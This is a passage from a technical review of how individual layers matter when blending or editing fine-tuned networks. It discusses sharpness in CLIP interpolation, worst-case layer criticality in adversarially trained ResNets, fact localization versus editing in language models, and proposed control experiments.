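*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* measures sensitivity by adding random noise to the weights in proportion to their size. The resulting sharpness is

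E[L(w + δ) − L(w)], with δ_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ|w_i|.

The study covers nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-A. Blending a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original CLIP produced a model that beat the original in some cases, but in others every blend did worse. Flatter networks, which have lower overall sharpness, tended to do worse under shift, although researchers often expect them to generalise better.

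The study measures a single layer's sharpness by adding noise to that layer of the fine-tuned model and then blending the whole network with the original. In the two successful models examined this way, at least one layer had almost zero sharpness at the α that gave the best accuracy, and accuracy declined beyond that α. Two models with no successful blend also had at least one layer with almost zero sharpness. The study therefore links these "straggler" layers to the failure of blending.

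The link is uncertain because four models is a small sample and the successful models had such layers too. In the next, more informative experiment, setting a random half of the straggler layers' fine-tuned weights to zero before blending prevented the collapse in accuracy in two of the failed models. This is surprising, since zeroing a weight normally moves it much further from its original value than fine-tuning does. Repeating this on other layers would show whether the effect is specific to the stragglers. If it is, a layer that seems unimportant under random noise can still determine whether a blend works.

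Zhu and colleagues looked for the most harmful change instead of a random one. They define the robust criticality of layer *i* as

max R(θ + Δ) − R(θ), over changes Δ to layer *i* with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1‖θ_i‖,

where R is the loss on adversarially attacked images. Every layer may change by up to 10% of its own size, so none looks safe merely because it moved less.

They then fine-tuned the least critical layer of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images and interpolated between its original and fine-tuned weights, which is essentially 1-LI with a rule for choosing the layer. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy without lowering accuracy under attack, which rose by about 0.3 points at first. Fine-tuning a critical layer instead gave the worst trade-off. Across several networks and datasets, the method raised both clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted images by around 1.5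 points compared with the adversarially trained network.

This is better evidence than the 1-LI curves, because Zhu and colleagues measured each layer's sensitivity before they edited it. They also prove that no edit within the 10% limit can raise the loss by more than the criticality. But they estimated this maximum with a few steps of gradient ascent on fixed attacked images, which can miss the worst change, so the estimate is not a guarantee. A high value also doesn't prove that fine-tuning will do harm, since it may move the weights in a harmless direction.

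The critical layer in the ResNet-18 was in the last of its four groups of blocks, whereas transplants into CLIP worked best at the very start of the network. The experiments differed in both the network and what they measured. The ResNet-18 experiment tested which layer is easiest to damage, while the CLIP experiment tested which layer transfers robustness to a new network.

### Locating and editing facts in language models

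In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether finding where a language model stores information helps to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which made the right answer unlikely. They restored the clean outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They then edited the fact at different layers with ROME, the rank-one method from the vision transformer comparison.

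Knowing where a fact seemed to be stored was almost useless for choosing the layer to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the result of the location test raised this to 94.8%. ROME had an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain among the other layers. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble the location test, the test explained only about 3% more of the variation.

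They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override information from another. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can control the answer, but the fact may still be stored elsewhere.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the problem clearer by comparing chosen locations with random ones in a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. An established method had picked 16 heads as the location of truthfulness. With that method's own edits, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads were often just as effective, and about as good as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 heads tried one at a time, five were as effective on their own.

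These results concern facts and truthful answers, not robustness to fog, so they are only a caution for image classifiers. They still suggest comparing the best edit of a supposedly special layer with the best edit of other layers. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiment, for example, most of the gain over the original model did not depend on finding the best block.

### Controls for the 1-LI experiments

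Three additions to the 1-LI experiments would help separate a layer's importance from the size of its edit. The first, a comparison at equal distance, needs no new training. A blend moves layer *l* by the relative distance

r = α‖Δ_l‖/‖W_l‖,

so one could plot the existing ImageNet-C accuracies against r instead of α. In the invented example, layer A at α = 1 and layer B at α = 0.25 have both moved by 1%. If the differences between layers disappeared on this plot, distance would be enough to explain them.

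The second control replaces the edit with a random change of the same size,

W_l + r‖W_l‖ E/‖E‖,

where E is a matrix of random numbers. If the edit does much more harm than several such changes, its direction matters and not only its size. If random changes do as much harm as the edit, the layer is sensitive in general. Random changes can miss a few especially harmful directions, so Zhu and colleagues' worst-case search would be a useful supplement.

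The third control takes a fully fine-tuned model and restores one layer to its original weights. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* includes the reverse experiment for two models, moving the original CLIP's layers one at a time towards their fine-tuned weights. Both directions are necessary. Suppose the original model is the invented network with a = 0 and b = 0, and fine-tuning changes both values to 1. Putting one edited layer into the original does no harm, which suggests that neither layer matters. Restoring one layer of the edited model removes the disturbance completely, which suggests that each layer is enough by itself. Both results are needed to show that each layer can compensate for the other.
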